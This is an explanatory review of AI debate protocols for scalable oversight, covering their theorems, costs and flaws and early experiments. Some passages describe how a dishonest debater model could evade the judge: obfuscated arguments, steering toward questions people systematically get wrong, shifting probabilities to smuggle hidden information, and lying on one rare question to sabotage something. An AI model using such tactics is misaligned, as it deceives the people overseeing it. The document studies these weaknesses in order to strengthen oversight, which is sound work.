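Different people often answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by having the oracle answer "yes" with some probability, as if the judge asked a person chosen at random. The writer can no longer give the correct answer at each step, because there may not be one, so it gives a probability instead. The protocol becomes:

1. At each step, the writer states the probability of a "yes".
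2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, which gives a fair random number as long as either debater is honest. The step's result is "yes" if this number is no greater than the stated probability.
3. The critic can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then puts that one question to many people. The writer loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from its figure, and wins otherwise.
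4. If the critic never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

In the caffeine example, the writer might say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people about that study.

The difficulty is that small errors add up. A writer could shade each of a million probabilities by an amount too small to detect and still change the outcome. The theorem therefore requires a smoothness condition, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Compare the program's behaviour with the true oracle *O* and with any other oracle *O*′. The program is *K*-Lipschitz if, on every input,

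|P(yes with *O*) − P(yes with *O*′)| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any one question).

When *K* is small, slight errors in the probabilities only slightly affect the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast averaging many people's answers with asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If every probability is off by one percentage point, the average is off by at most one point. But if each of 1,000 answers has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being flipped, the odd-or-even result is right only about 57 per cent of the time. They argue that a question this sensitive to small errors was hardly worth asking.

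Under this condition, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this, to about 98 per cent with 101 independent runs. An honest writer gives probabilities accurate enough to survive any challenge. If a dishonest writer stays close to the true probabilities, the smoothness condition keeps the verdict almost unchanged. If it strays further, it loses when the critic stops the debate.

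The honest debaters' time is proportional to *K*²*T* log *T*, and the number of questions to people is proportional to *K*². The number of questions doesn't depend on *T*, but it is very large. In the published protocol, the judge samples 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1 that is about 20 million people's answers to one disputed question, because the judge has to tell whether the writer's figure is off by a sixth of a percentage point. Running the million-step program with real people would take at most a million answers. Debate would save human effort only on tasks with more than about 20 million judgments, and a larger *K* raises that threshold. A tighter proof could probably reduce the figure a good deal, but as it stands the theorem describes how time and human input grow, and no one could use it to plan the resources for a training run.

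The proof is unusually secure because a computer has checked it. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's documentation, describes a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The Lean proof confirms that the protocol gives the right verdict, but for running time it counts only questions to the oracle. Irving (2023) announced the project in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

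Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, found that a debater can shift its probabilities slightly up or down, within the tolerance the judge has to allow, to convey something unrelated to the question and still win with the correct answer. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The critic can limit this by looking for a persistent bias over many rounds, though this gives the judge more work. The theorem guarantees a correct verdict, but it doesn't rule out a debater also influencing what the judge believes about something else.

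The theorem's assumptions about human judgment are a more basic limitation. It allows for random disagreement between people, but if most people get a question wrong, it counts the wrong answer as correct. It also assumes that the debaters can predict people's answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both as open problems.

### How little the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit the judge reads, including the critic's pointer. That is why the judge's work grows with the logarithm of the task's size in that paper but stays constant in the doubly-efficient theorem.

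If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, the judge must also read at least about log₂ *n* bits. Each bit it reads can direct it to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *q* bits has fewer than 2^*q* places it could ever look, and those places must include all *n* input bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

For an input of *n* = 1,000,000 bits, the minimum is around 20 queries, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this many is enough however complex the problem. Their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit needed to describe the judge's procedure. It is about 43 bits if the circuit has *n*² gates and about 63 if it has *n*³. These bounds are still small, but the paper leaves open whether so few bits are enough when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to consult a human oracle.

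### The price of writing everything out

The guarantee for debaters with limited computing power depends on someone producing the entire argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the doubly-efficient work, explains why this may be impossible in practice. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that lets it answer a question in a few steps that no person could judge. An argument that people could judge might have to be as long as the training data.

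Recursive debate would avoid this by expanding only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose the writer solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the writer would write out the first 1,000 steps, the critic would pick one, and the writer would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. With a third level, the writer would produce 3,000 steps instead of a billion. But recursion brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, since the critic may be unable to tell which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute.

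The post describes how the critic might expose such a bluff. In the factoring case, the critic could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the writer where the factors of the product lie. The critic already knows the answer, and a writer that claims it can answer such questions would have to answer this one. The test needs planted questions that look exactly like real ones, and for some problems built on cryptographic functions, producing even one question with a known answer is too hard. It is also unclear in general when failing a planted question shows that the writer was bluffing about the real one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to recursion in their next protocol, but without planted questions.

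## Prover-estimator debate: an answer to obfuscated arguments

In a recursive debate, the critic has to identify which part of the argument is wrong, which is practically impossible when the argument is obfuscated. In prover-estimator debate, the critic is called the estimator and only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover, who made the argument, then chooses which part to debate next. If neither player can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

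Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. Its main theorem contained an error, which they corrected in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability and the scale of the rewards.

### The rules

The prover and the estimator are models of similar ability. They agree in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of its subclaims are true". A debate of depth *d* then runs as follows:

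1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can also express how the answers are related, for example that exactly one of ten subclaims is false.
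5. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from these probabilities and combines them into a verdict on the claim. This verdict settles the prover's bet from step 2.
6. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the players return to step 2 with that subclaim.
7. After *d* splits, a person judges the last subclaim, which settles the last bet.

Each bet pays the prover

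stake × *s* × (*v* − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability and *v* is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The sign *s* is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 30 per cent chance and the prover said "too low". If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims also make the claim true 30 per cent of the time, the prover gains 0.7 in three cases out of ten and loses 0.3 in the other seven, which averages to zero. If they make it true 80 per cent of the time, the prover gains 0.5 on average. The prover also gets a small starting reward if its answer matches a verdict drawn from the estimator's first probability.

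All the bets except the last compare the estimator's probabilities with one another, so they need no human input. An estimator could pass those checks with a consistent set of false probabilities, which the human judgment at the end is meant to catch. Each debate needs only one human answer, because each probability along the path has to agree with the ones below it.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a simpler version in which the judge decides in each round whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Experiments in ordinary language may have to work this way, since few real arguments come with an exact rule for combining their parts. The judge's work would then grow with the number of rounds.

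### Stability

The estimator can also lie by giving a true claim a low probability. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all of its 100 subclaims are true, and all of them are. The estimator could say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. These probabilities are consistent, but the estimator is completely wrong about the main claim. Because it is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, an honest prover would gain almost nothing by betting against any one of those estimates.

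The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the verdict. An argument has stability *ρ* if, for any error rate *ε*, the verdict is wrong at most a fraction *ρε* of the time when each subclaim's answer is wrong at most a fraction *ε* of the time. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a drug that counts as effective if more than half of the studies of it are favourable. In their example, 60 out of 90 are, so at least 15 of the favourable studies have to be wrong at once to overturn the verdict. If each of the 60 is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an average of 0.6 are wrong. In the worst case, the wrong studies always come in groups of 15, which can happen at most 0.6/15, or 4 per cent, of the time. An error rate of 1 per cent in the studies thus leads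 to an error rate of at most 4 per cent in the verdict, so *ρ* = 4.

The same calculation gives very different values for other results:

| Favourable studies out of 90 | Errors needed to overturn the verdict | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 2 |
| 60 | 15 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 46 | 1 | 46 |

If the claim were that every one of the 90 studies is favourable, *ρ* would be 90.

### Why the stakes grow

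The stake grows by a factor of *ρ* each round. With *ρ* = 4, depth 3 and a last stake of 1, the four stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The starting reward is 1/256, one step below the first stake.

The growth makes up for the way a lying estimator can shrink its error as the debate goes on. Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of 0.2, an error of 0.8. By the definition of stability, its probabilities for the subclaims can only be consistent with this if it is off by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 on one of them. An honest prover picks that subclaim. If the estimator keeps its story consistent, its error can shrink by a factor of four each time:

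| Claim under debate | Smallest consistent error | Stake | Prover's gain if the estimator is caught here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 0.8 | 1/64 | 0.0125 |
| First subclaim | 0.2 | 1/16 | 0.0125 |
| Second subclaim | 0.05 | 1/4 | 0.0125 |
| Third subclaim, judged by a person | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.0125 |

If the estimator gives honest probabilities after its first lie, it loses the first bet, and if it stays consistent to the end, it loses the last one. Either way, it loses at least 0.0125 on average. With equal stakes, it would lose 64 times less by waiting until the end. The lie also denies the prover its starting reward, but that saves the estimator only 0.8/256, or about 0.003, a quarter of what it later loses.

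### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Now suppose the prover is lying and has split a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither player knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a near-zero probability of being true and each subclaim a one-in-ten (1/*q*) chance of being false.

The prover has to pick a subclaim and bet. If it says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. That averages zero, as does saying "too high". The prover can use the same trick on the next subclaim, but the estimator can again spread its doubt evenly, and its probabilities are by then typically off by only about 1/*q*², or one in a hundred. The prover also gets almost none of the starting reward, because the estimator gave its false answer a probability near zero.

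The estimator can treat the factoring argument the same way. It runs a primality test, concludes that the number has factors, and spreads its doubt over the intervals without having to find a factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this with reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function. A reviewer may be confident that the function has bugs without being able to locate any, and the author may not know where they are either. Under these rules the reviewer can say so, and the author has to supply better evidence, such as tests.

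The zero average depends on the prover knowing no more than the estimator. A prover who deliberately hid the false subclaim could pick one of the nine true ones, say "too low", and gain 0.1 every time. When a reader of the post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two players should be similar models and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. He expects a much stronger or very different prover to find arguments the estimator can't defend against.

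A second weakness is that the prover both writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Another reader pointed out that the prover could steer the debate towards a question that people systematically get wrong. An estimator that gives the true probability would then lose the last bet, and one that predicts the human error might have to contradict its earlier estimates. Irving agreed that systematic bias could break the method. Some protocols may resist certain kinds of bias, but he considers systematic bias a large open problem.

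### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem requires that the question have a stable argument and that the prover know the right answer to every subclaim in it. An honest prover can then earn roughly the starting reward or more, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power the estimator has.

The soundness theorem shows that for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most the starting reward multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that always answers incorrectly therefore earns almost nothing on average. The limit applies to the average over many questions, so a wrong answer can still win an individual debate.

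Soundness doesn't require stability. If a question has no stable argument, the prover may be unable to earn the reward for a true answer, but it still can't expect to gain from a false one. Brown-Cohen and Irving say stability is needed for usefulness, not for safety. A developer could therefore use the protocol without being sure that stable arguments exist, but might end up with a model that isn't much use.

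The Stackelberg theorem combines the two results and requires the prover to commit to a strategy first. An honest prover can do this safely because telling the truth works against every estimator, whereas the estimator has no strategy that works against every prover. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. The estimates are then repeatedly corrected wherever the given prover could tell them from the truth, until that prover can find no difference worth betting on. A different prover might notice different errors, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed before the corrections begin.

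Nobody could train an estimator by following this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. The proof shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. Ordinary training would have to produce it from wins and losses. Guan and Hou (2026) tried a small version of this with a one-billion-parameter model in *When Debate Fails*, and honest play did not emerge.

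### The numbers for a small debate

The Stackelberg theorem guarantees correct answers on at least a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions. For *ε* = 0.01, that is 95 per cent. To get this, two quantities must stay below

*ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1).

One is the share of questions on which the assumptions fail, either because there is no stable argument or because the prover doesn't know all the answers. The other is how far each player's average payoff falls short of the average payoff of its best strategy. With *ρ* = 4 and depth 3, the limit is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004.

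The assumptions may therefore fail on at most one question in about 25,600. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm such a low failure rate for research tasks whose answers people can't check, and a model that sometimes misjudges its own subclaims would easily exceed it. The limit on play is just as strict. The reward for honesty is 1/256, so a player may fall short by only 1 per cent of that. If payoffs varied by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring an average this precisely would take more than six million debates.

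The limit also depends heavily on how sturdy the arguments are. With *ρ* = 2 it rises to about 0.0006, and with *ρ* = 10 it falls to one in a million. The 95 per cent guarantee applies only within these limits, but the theorem doesn't show that debate fails outside them, and training might tolerate much larger errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in the 2025 version that developers could use the prover's average payoff to check whether training had worked. In this example, a fully honest prover would earn about 0.0039 per debate, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time would earn about 0.0037. The test assumes that the estimator is close to the best possible one, because a lying prover could reach the same payoff against a poorly trained estimator.

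### The cost of the estimator

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the extra amount grows with a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. A set of *q* yes-or-no answers has 2^*q* possible combinations, and the proof uses a probability for each one.

| Subclaims per split (*q*) | Combinations of answers (2^*q*) | Cost factor (2^(3*q*)) | Claims at the bottom of a depth-3 tree |
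|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 27 |
| 6 | 64 | 262,144 | 216 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion | 1,000 |

The human still answers one question per debate in every row. But at *q* = 10, replacing 1,000 human judgments would take a billion times as much computing, and few developers would accept that trade. The drug argument with 90 studies in a single split would take about 10⁸¹ times as much computing, so it would have to be rearranged into much smaller steps, possibly with a different *ρ*.

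Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as constant as problems get larger, which is why they can call the estimator's effort comparable to the prover's. This is normal in complexity theory, but whether anyone can run the protocol depends on the size of *q*. Debate saves work over checking every claim when *ρ* is well below *q*, as it is with many studies and a clear majority, but a large *q* also means the estimator in the proof needs a lot of computation. A trained neural network might learn good probabilities without listing every combination, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

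### True arguments that lose

The protocol avoids obfuscation by not rewarding arguments that depend on every detail, even though some of them are correct. In an example from Li and colleagues, 50 out of 99 published papers support a claim that needs a majority. One mistaken paper would reverse the verdict, so *ρ* is 50. At depth 3, the limit on failed assumptions and imperfect play would be about 1.6 in a billion. If the developer instead sets the stakes for *ρ* = 4, an honest prover may lose with this argument even when all 50 papers are right. Li and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a review of published papers, but a mathematical proof also fails if one step is wrong.

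Barnes raised this problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She noted that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs all of its steps. The 2026 definition allows such arguments, but the limit shrinks in proportion to their length, and the protocol is no better for them than checking steps at random. A proof of 128 steps can be halved seven times, with *ρ* = 2 at each split, and the limit is again about 0.00004. A proof of about a million steps needs 20 splits, and the limit is around five in a billion.

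Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but then some honest arguments lose too. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in their original post.

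She saw two ways debate could still work. First, obfuscation might be rare in practice, perhaps because most things a model knows can be supported by a short, sturdy argument. The honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol could detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one.

How often sturdy arguments exist is an empirical question. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute suggested testing it with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau was not sure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

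The 2025 version used independent evidence to make fragile arguments stable. Where the original argument relied on one human judgment, the prover would supply many separate pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. This works only if the pieces are independent. If ten studies all use the same faulty dataset, they may all be wrong, and the vote would then confirm a false claim. The protocol doesn't check for this, so safety depends on the evidence being independent when stability is achieved this way, even though stability itself is not a safety condition. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

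### The error in the first preprint

The 2025 preprint used a stricter definition of stability, in which *ρ* had to be less than 1, so an error of *ε* in the subclaims had to cause an error smaller than *ε* in the main claim. This is possible if errors are more or less independent, because a majority vote then cancels most of them out, but not if they can all occur together. Suppose that all the studies are wrong together 1 per cent of the time and all are right otherwise. Each study then has an error rate of 1 per cent, and so does the verdict. Under the 2026 definition, *ρ* is therefore at least 1 for any verdict that errors could overturn.

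The old rules allowed this kind of correlation. The estimator gave its probability for each subclaim after seeing the answers that the protocol had drawn for the earlier ones, and that probability went on to the next round. In the example with ten subclaims and one hidden flaw, an estimator that believes exactly one subclaim is false must call the tenth certainly false if the first nine answers come out "true", and certainly true if one of them comes out "false". But the draws are random, and the tenth subclaim is true nine times out of ten regardless of the earlier answers. By always picking the tenth subclaim and betting against the estimator, a lying prover gains 0.18 on average from a last stake of 1.

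The estimator could avoid this by giving every subclaim a 90 per cent chance regardless of the draws. All ten would then come out "true" about 35 per cent of the time. This contradicts the estimator's near-certainty that the main claim is false, and the prover could bet on that contradiction instead. So a lying prover could earn more than the old soundness theorem allowed. The 2026 definition uses each subclaim's overall error rate and allows any correlation between the errors.

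The correction also improved the stakes by letting them grow more slowly. In the 2025 version, they had to grow fast enough for each bet to outweigh all the earlier ones, which meant a factor of 800 per round for *ε* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 1/2. At depth 3, the starting reward was about two trillionths of the last stake, compared with 1/256 in the revised example. Other figures got slightly worse. The guaranteed accuracy fell from 1 − 4*ε* to 1 − 5*ε*, and the compute factor rose from 2^(2*q*) to 2^(3*q*).

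The main idea remains, with corrected versions of the completeness, soundness and Stackelberg theorems. The earlier result that enough independent evidence makes *ρ* equal to 1/2 cannot hold under the new definition, because even a unanimous vote among 90 studies has *ρ* = 2. The revised guarantee still covers only the average question and requires the prover to lead. Li and colleagues set out to remove both limits in October 2026.

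## The October 2026 debate protocol: honesty as a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has the hardest job, because it must give good probabilities for claims it can't check. Li and colleagues remove that job. Bob, the second debater in their protocol, needs to know how the parts of the argument combine, but not whether any of them is true. He then picks one part at random.

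### The rules

The players agree in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, on the number of splits *d*, and on a limit *ρ* on how sensitive an argument may be to errors. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice, the first debater, answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Her answers must combine to give the answer she has already given, or she loses.
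3. Bob works out how sensitive the argument is. If the result is above *ρ*, Alice loses at once.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument. The players return to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. After *d* splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her, and Bob wins if not.

Suppose Alice is defending a statistical assumption in a social science paper. The rule is that the assumption holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice claims that 66 of them are and do. If she is wrong about the assumption, at most 49 papers meet that test, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and his chance of finding a false one is at least 17 in 66, slightly better than one in four. He ignores the other 33 papers, since a mistake there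 could only strengthen her case. When he finds a false claim, Alice has to defend it by splitting it into new subclaims, and he gets the same kind of chance again.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob can treat the 66 papers alike because each counts for one vote. When some parts of an argument matter more than others, he has to pick those parts more often. Li and colleagues find the right probabilities with *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read.

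A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims with the property that reversing all of Alice's answers in it would change the verdict. Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more. The weights in each sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and he makes the total of all the weights as small as he can:

minimise *t*₁ + … + *t*_*q*, with the *t*ᵢ in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

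This is a linear program, meaning it only involves adding quantities and keeping the sums within limits. The smallest possible total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

For example, suppose a drug deserves approval if its safety review is sound and at least two of three trials show a benefit. Alice says all four subclaims are true. Reversing the answer about the review would change the verdict, so the review needs a weight of 1. Reversing the answers about any two trials would also change it, so each trial needs a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, so Bob picks the review 40 per cent of the time and each trial 20 per cent of the time. If the drug doesn't deserve approval, either the review is unsound or at least two trials failed to show a benefit, and either way Bob has at least a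 40 per cent chance of picking a false answer. If he picked all four equally often, Alice could lie about the review alone and cut his chance of catching her to 25 per cent.

In the general one-round case, if Alice's claim is false but her answers support it, correcting all her false answers would change the verdict. These answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most *ρ*, so Bob's chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/*ρ*.

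Bob solves the *dual* of the program that defines the measure. The original program gives weights to the sensitive blocks instead, and maximizes their total while the blocks that contain any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 together. The two programs always have the same optimum. The original one describes how thinly a liar can spread her errors. If she picks a block at random in proportion to its weight and lies about everything in it, each subclaim is false at most 1/*ρ* of the time, yet the verdict is always wrong. This is the stability condition of prover-estimator debate in another form, so *ρ* is the same number in both protocols.

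The sensitivity depends on both the rule and what Alice claims. If she says that all *n* steps of a proof are right, every step gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is *n*. If she says that the proof fails and only step 7 is wrong, the sensitivity is 1 and Bob goes straight to step 7.

The robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for a single prover is a special case with equal weights. A verdict that survives errors in any 1 per cent of the answers has a sensitivity of at most 100. But their prover works on a computation fixed from the start, whereas Alice can choose each split during the debate.

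### The numbers for 99 subclaims

With 66 favourable papers, the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, which passes a limit of 4. Suppose the debate has three splits, each into 99 subclaims, and every split passes the same limit. If Alice's main answer is false, Bob catches her in a single run with probability at least

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

A single debate may have only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. That is too low to rely on, so the players repeat the debate, and a single loss counts against Alice. The chance that a lie goes uncaught in 293 runs is at most (63/64)²⁹³, or about 1 per cent.

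Each run needs one human judgment, so reaching 99 per cent confidence takes 293 judgments. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. A careful checker wouldn't need all of them, because 50 confirmed papers make a majority, but confirming 50 at every split would still take 50³ = 125,000 judgments.

The protocol no longer reduces the work if Alice's claim rests on 50 of the 99 papers. The sensitivity is then 50, so under a limit of 4 Bob objects and wins. If the limit were raised to 50, one run would catch a lie with a probability of only 1 in 125,000, and 99 per cent confidence would take about 576,000 runs. Making all 125,000 judgments would take less work and give certainty.

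Obfuscated arguments fail for the same reason. If Alice claims that a large number is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor, the sensitivity is 10, and Bob wins without knowing any factor. She could keep the sensitivity at 2 by splitting the range in two each time, but with about 1,000 splits, as in the earlier factoring example, Bob's chance per run would fall to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To stop obfuscation, the developer therefore has to limit the depth as well as *ρ*.

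Alice has to state 297 answers in each run, and an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows them all. Bob's work depends on the combining rule. For a majority vote, anyone can write down his weights by hand. For an arbitrary rule with *q* subclaims, he may have to consider almost 2^*q* blocks, which is about 1,000 for ten subclaims but far too many for 99. The theorems bound Alice's computing time but not Bob's.

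### What improves on prover-estimator debate

| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities for all subclaims | Object, or sample one subclaim |
| If Alice's answer is false | She gains little on average over many questions | Bob catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d* per run, on any question |
| Bob's best strategy | Depends on Alice's | Is the same against every Alice |
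| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

An average guarantee is weak against rare lies. Suppose a model answers all but one of a million questions honestly, and lies on the one where a false answer would let it sabotage something important. Its average payoff hardly changes, so the theorem for prover-estimator debate doesn't rule this out. With 293 runs of the October protocol at *ρ* = 4 and depth 3, that lie has the same 99 per cent chance of being exposed as any other. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but by October four of the six researchers had published a protocol that doesn't use one.

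The equilibrium changes because of Bob's instructions. An estimator has to suit the particular prover it faces, but Bob does the same calculation and random draw whatever Alice does. An honest Alice doesn't have to adapt either. She wins every run if she knows the answers and has an argument within the limit.

"Dominant" needs qualification for Bob. If he knew which paper was false, he would do better in a single run by choosing it than by sampling. A lying Alice may win 63 single runs out of 64. Sampling is close to the best strategy only when the players repeat the debate many times, because it then gives Bob a 99 per cent chance of winning, and no other strategy can improve much on that.

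Honesty is dominant for Alice only where a sturdy argument exists. If the truth rests on 50 papers out of 99, an honest Alice is certain to lose. A lie that looks sturdy, such as a claim that only 33 papers are favourable, could have up to a 1 per cent chance of surviving 293 runs, so the rewards on such a question slightly favour lying. A developer would have to leave these questions out or let Alice decline to answer, which the published rules don't allow.

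The theorem also assumes that people judge every final subclaim correctly. If they got 1 per cent of them wrong at random, an honest Alice would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of 293 runs. A verdict that requires her to win all 293 has a sensitivity of 293, and the protocol would itself reject an argument that sensitive. If people's mistakes were independent, asking five people about each final subclaim and taking the majority answer would cut her risk to about 0.3 per cent, but it would require 1,465 judgments.

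### Does it make training easier?

Li and colleagues claim in one sentence that dominant strategies are much easier to train for, but they give no proof, experiment or citation. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can train the debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. These claims seem to conflict, but they could both be true if training for Stackelberg equilibria is possible but difficult. Neither paper reports a training run.

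The protocol offers a better reason for optimism. When the combining rule is simple, an ordinary program can play Bob, so the developer has to train only Alice, against an opponent that never changes. An estimator, by contrast, has to learn its probabilities while the prover is learning to exploit them.

The weak reward signal is a reason for doubt. At *ρ* = 4 and depth 3, an honest Alice wins every run and a lying one can win 98.4 per cent of them, so training on single runs would have to pick up that small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover-estimator debate needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to give a useful signal, and the October protocol scales the same way. Using 293 runs per question makes the signal much clearer, but each training example then takes 293 times as many runs.

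Alice must also learn to answer correctly and find sturdy arguments, so a safety case like the one by Buhl and colleagues would still need separate evidence that training had worked.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who is honest, sees the entire tree of claims, and may question Alice as much as it likes. The checker can learn what people would say about the final subclaims only by asking, one subclaim at a time. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, then a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the human answers turn out to be, needs at least

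(1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d*

questions. For 99 per cent accuracy at *ρ* = 4 and depth 3, that is 63 questions. The protocol's 293 is less than five times as many, and both numbers grow in proportion to *ρ*^*d*.

The proof reverses Bob's argument. However a checker divides its attention among the 66 favourable papers, some group of 17 gets at most 17/66 of it. Changing the truth about those 17 would change the verdict, and the checker can't detect the change unless it queries one of them. Repeating this at each split produces a set of final subclaims that could overturn the main claim but gets at most 1/*ρ*^*d* of the checker's attention. The proof requires the final subclaims to be different questions, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

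This bears on Barnes's complaint that prover-estimator debate makes some honest arguments lose. Under these assumptions, even with better rules, a checker can't safely accept a fragile argument without asking roughly *ρ*^*d* questions, which is about a million for a proof of a million steps.

People may have to answer fewer than 63 questions, because the bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, and Bob can predict people's answers to his own questions instead of asking them. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer here, although its debaters would have to work through the whole tree. Bob could also play the 293 runs using his own predictions and show a person only a run that he expects to win. That would save human time, but it would reward him for finding questions that people get wrong.

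Getting below *ρ*^*d* requires giving up some assumption, most obviously that human judgment is a black box. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and the prover has limited computing power, their verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question, even if the computation is fragile. Roughly, two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so checking almost any point exposes a false set of answers. Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, which a standard construction can turn into such polynomials. For human judgment, someone would have to supply the polynomial's value at points that don't correspond to any real question. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment well enough for methods like this, though they leave open that a milder assumption might help.

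Some subclaims need no human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean, where software checks every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would handle many of the fragile arguments that people most want to accept. Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could use what Bob knows. Their Bob may be as capable as Alice, but he never uses that ability to judge whether a subclaim is true.

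## Experiments with language models as debaters and judges

If honesty is the best strategy in a debate, the honest side should usually win, and the judge should be more accurate than without the debate. Researchers have been testing this since 2022, mostly with simpler rules than the theorists use, in which two sides argue for a few turns and a judge picks one. When the experimenters give one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, the honest side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. When a debater picks its own answer, the judge's accuracy also depends on how often that answer is right.

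Most of the experiments used prompted models, which follow an instruction to argue for a given answer. A prompted model has had no practice against the judge, so it may overlook lies that would have worked. Equilibrium arguments concern players who have found their best strategies, so these results are weak evidence for or against those arguments. Experiments that train models to win test those arguments more directly, but there are far fewer of them.

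### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first ones in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

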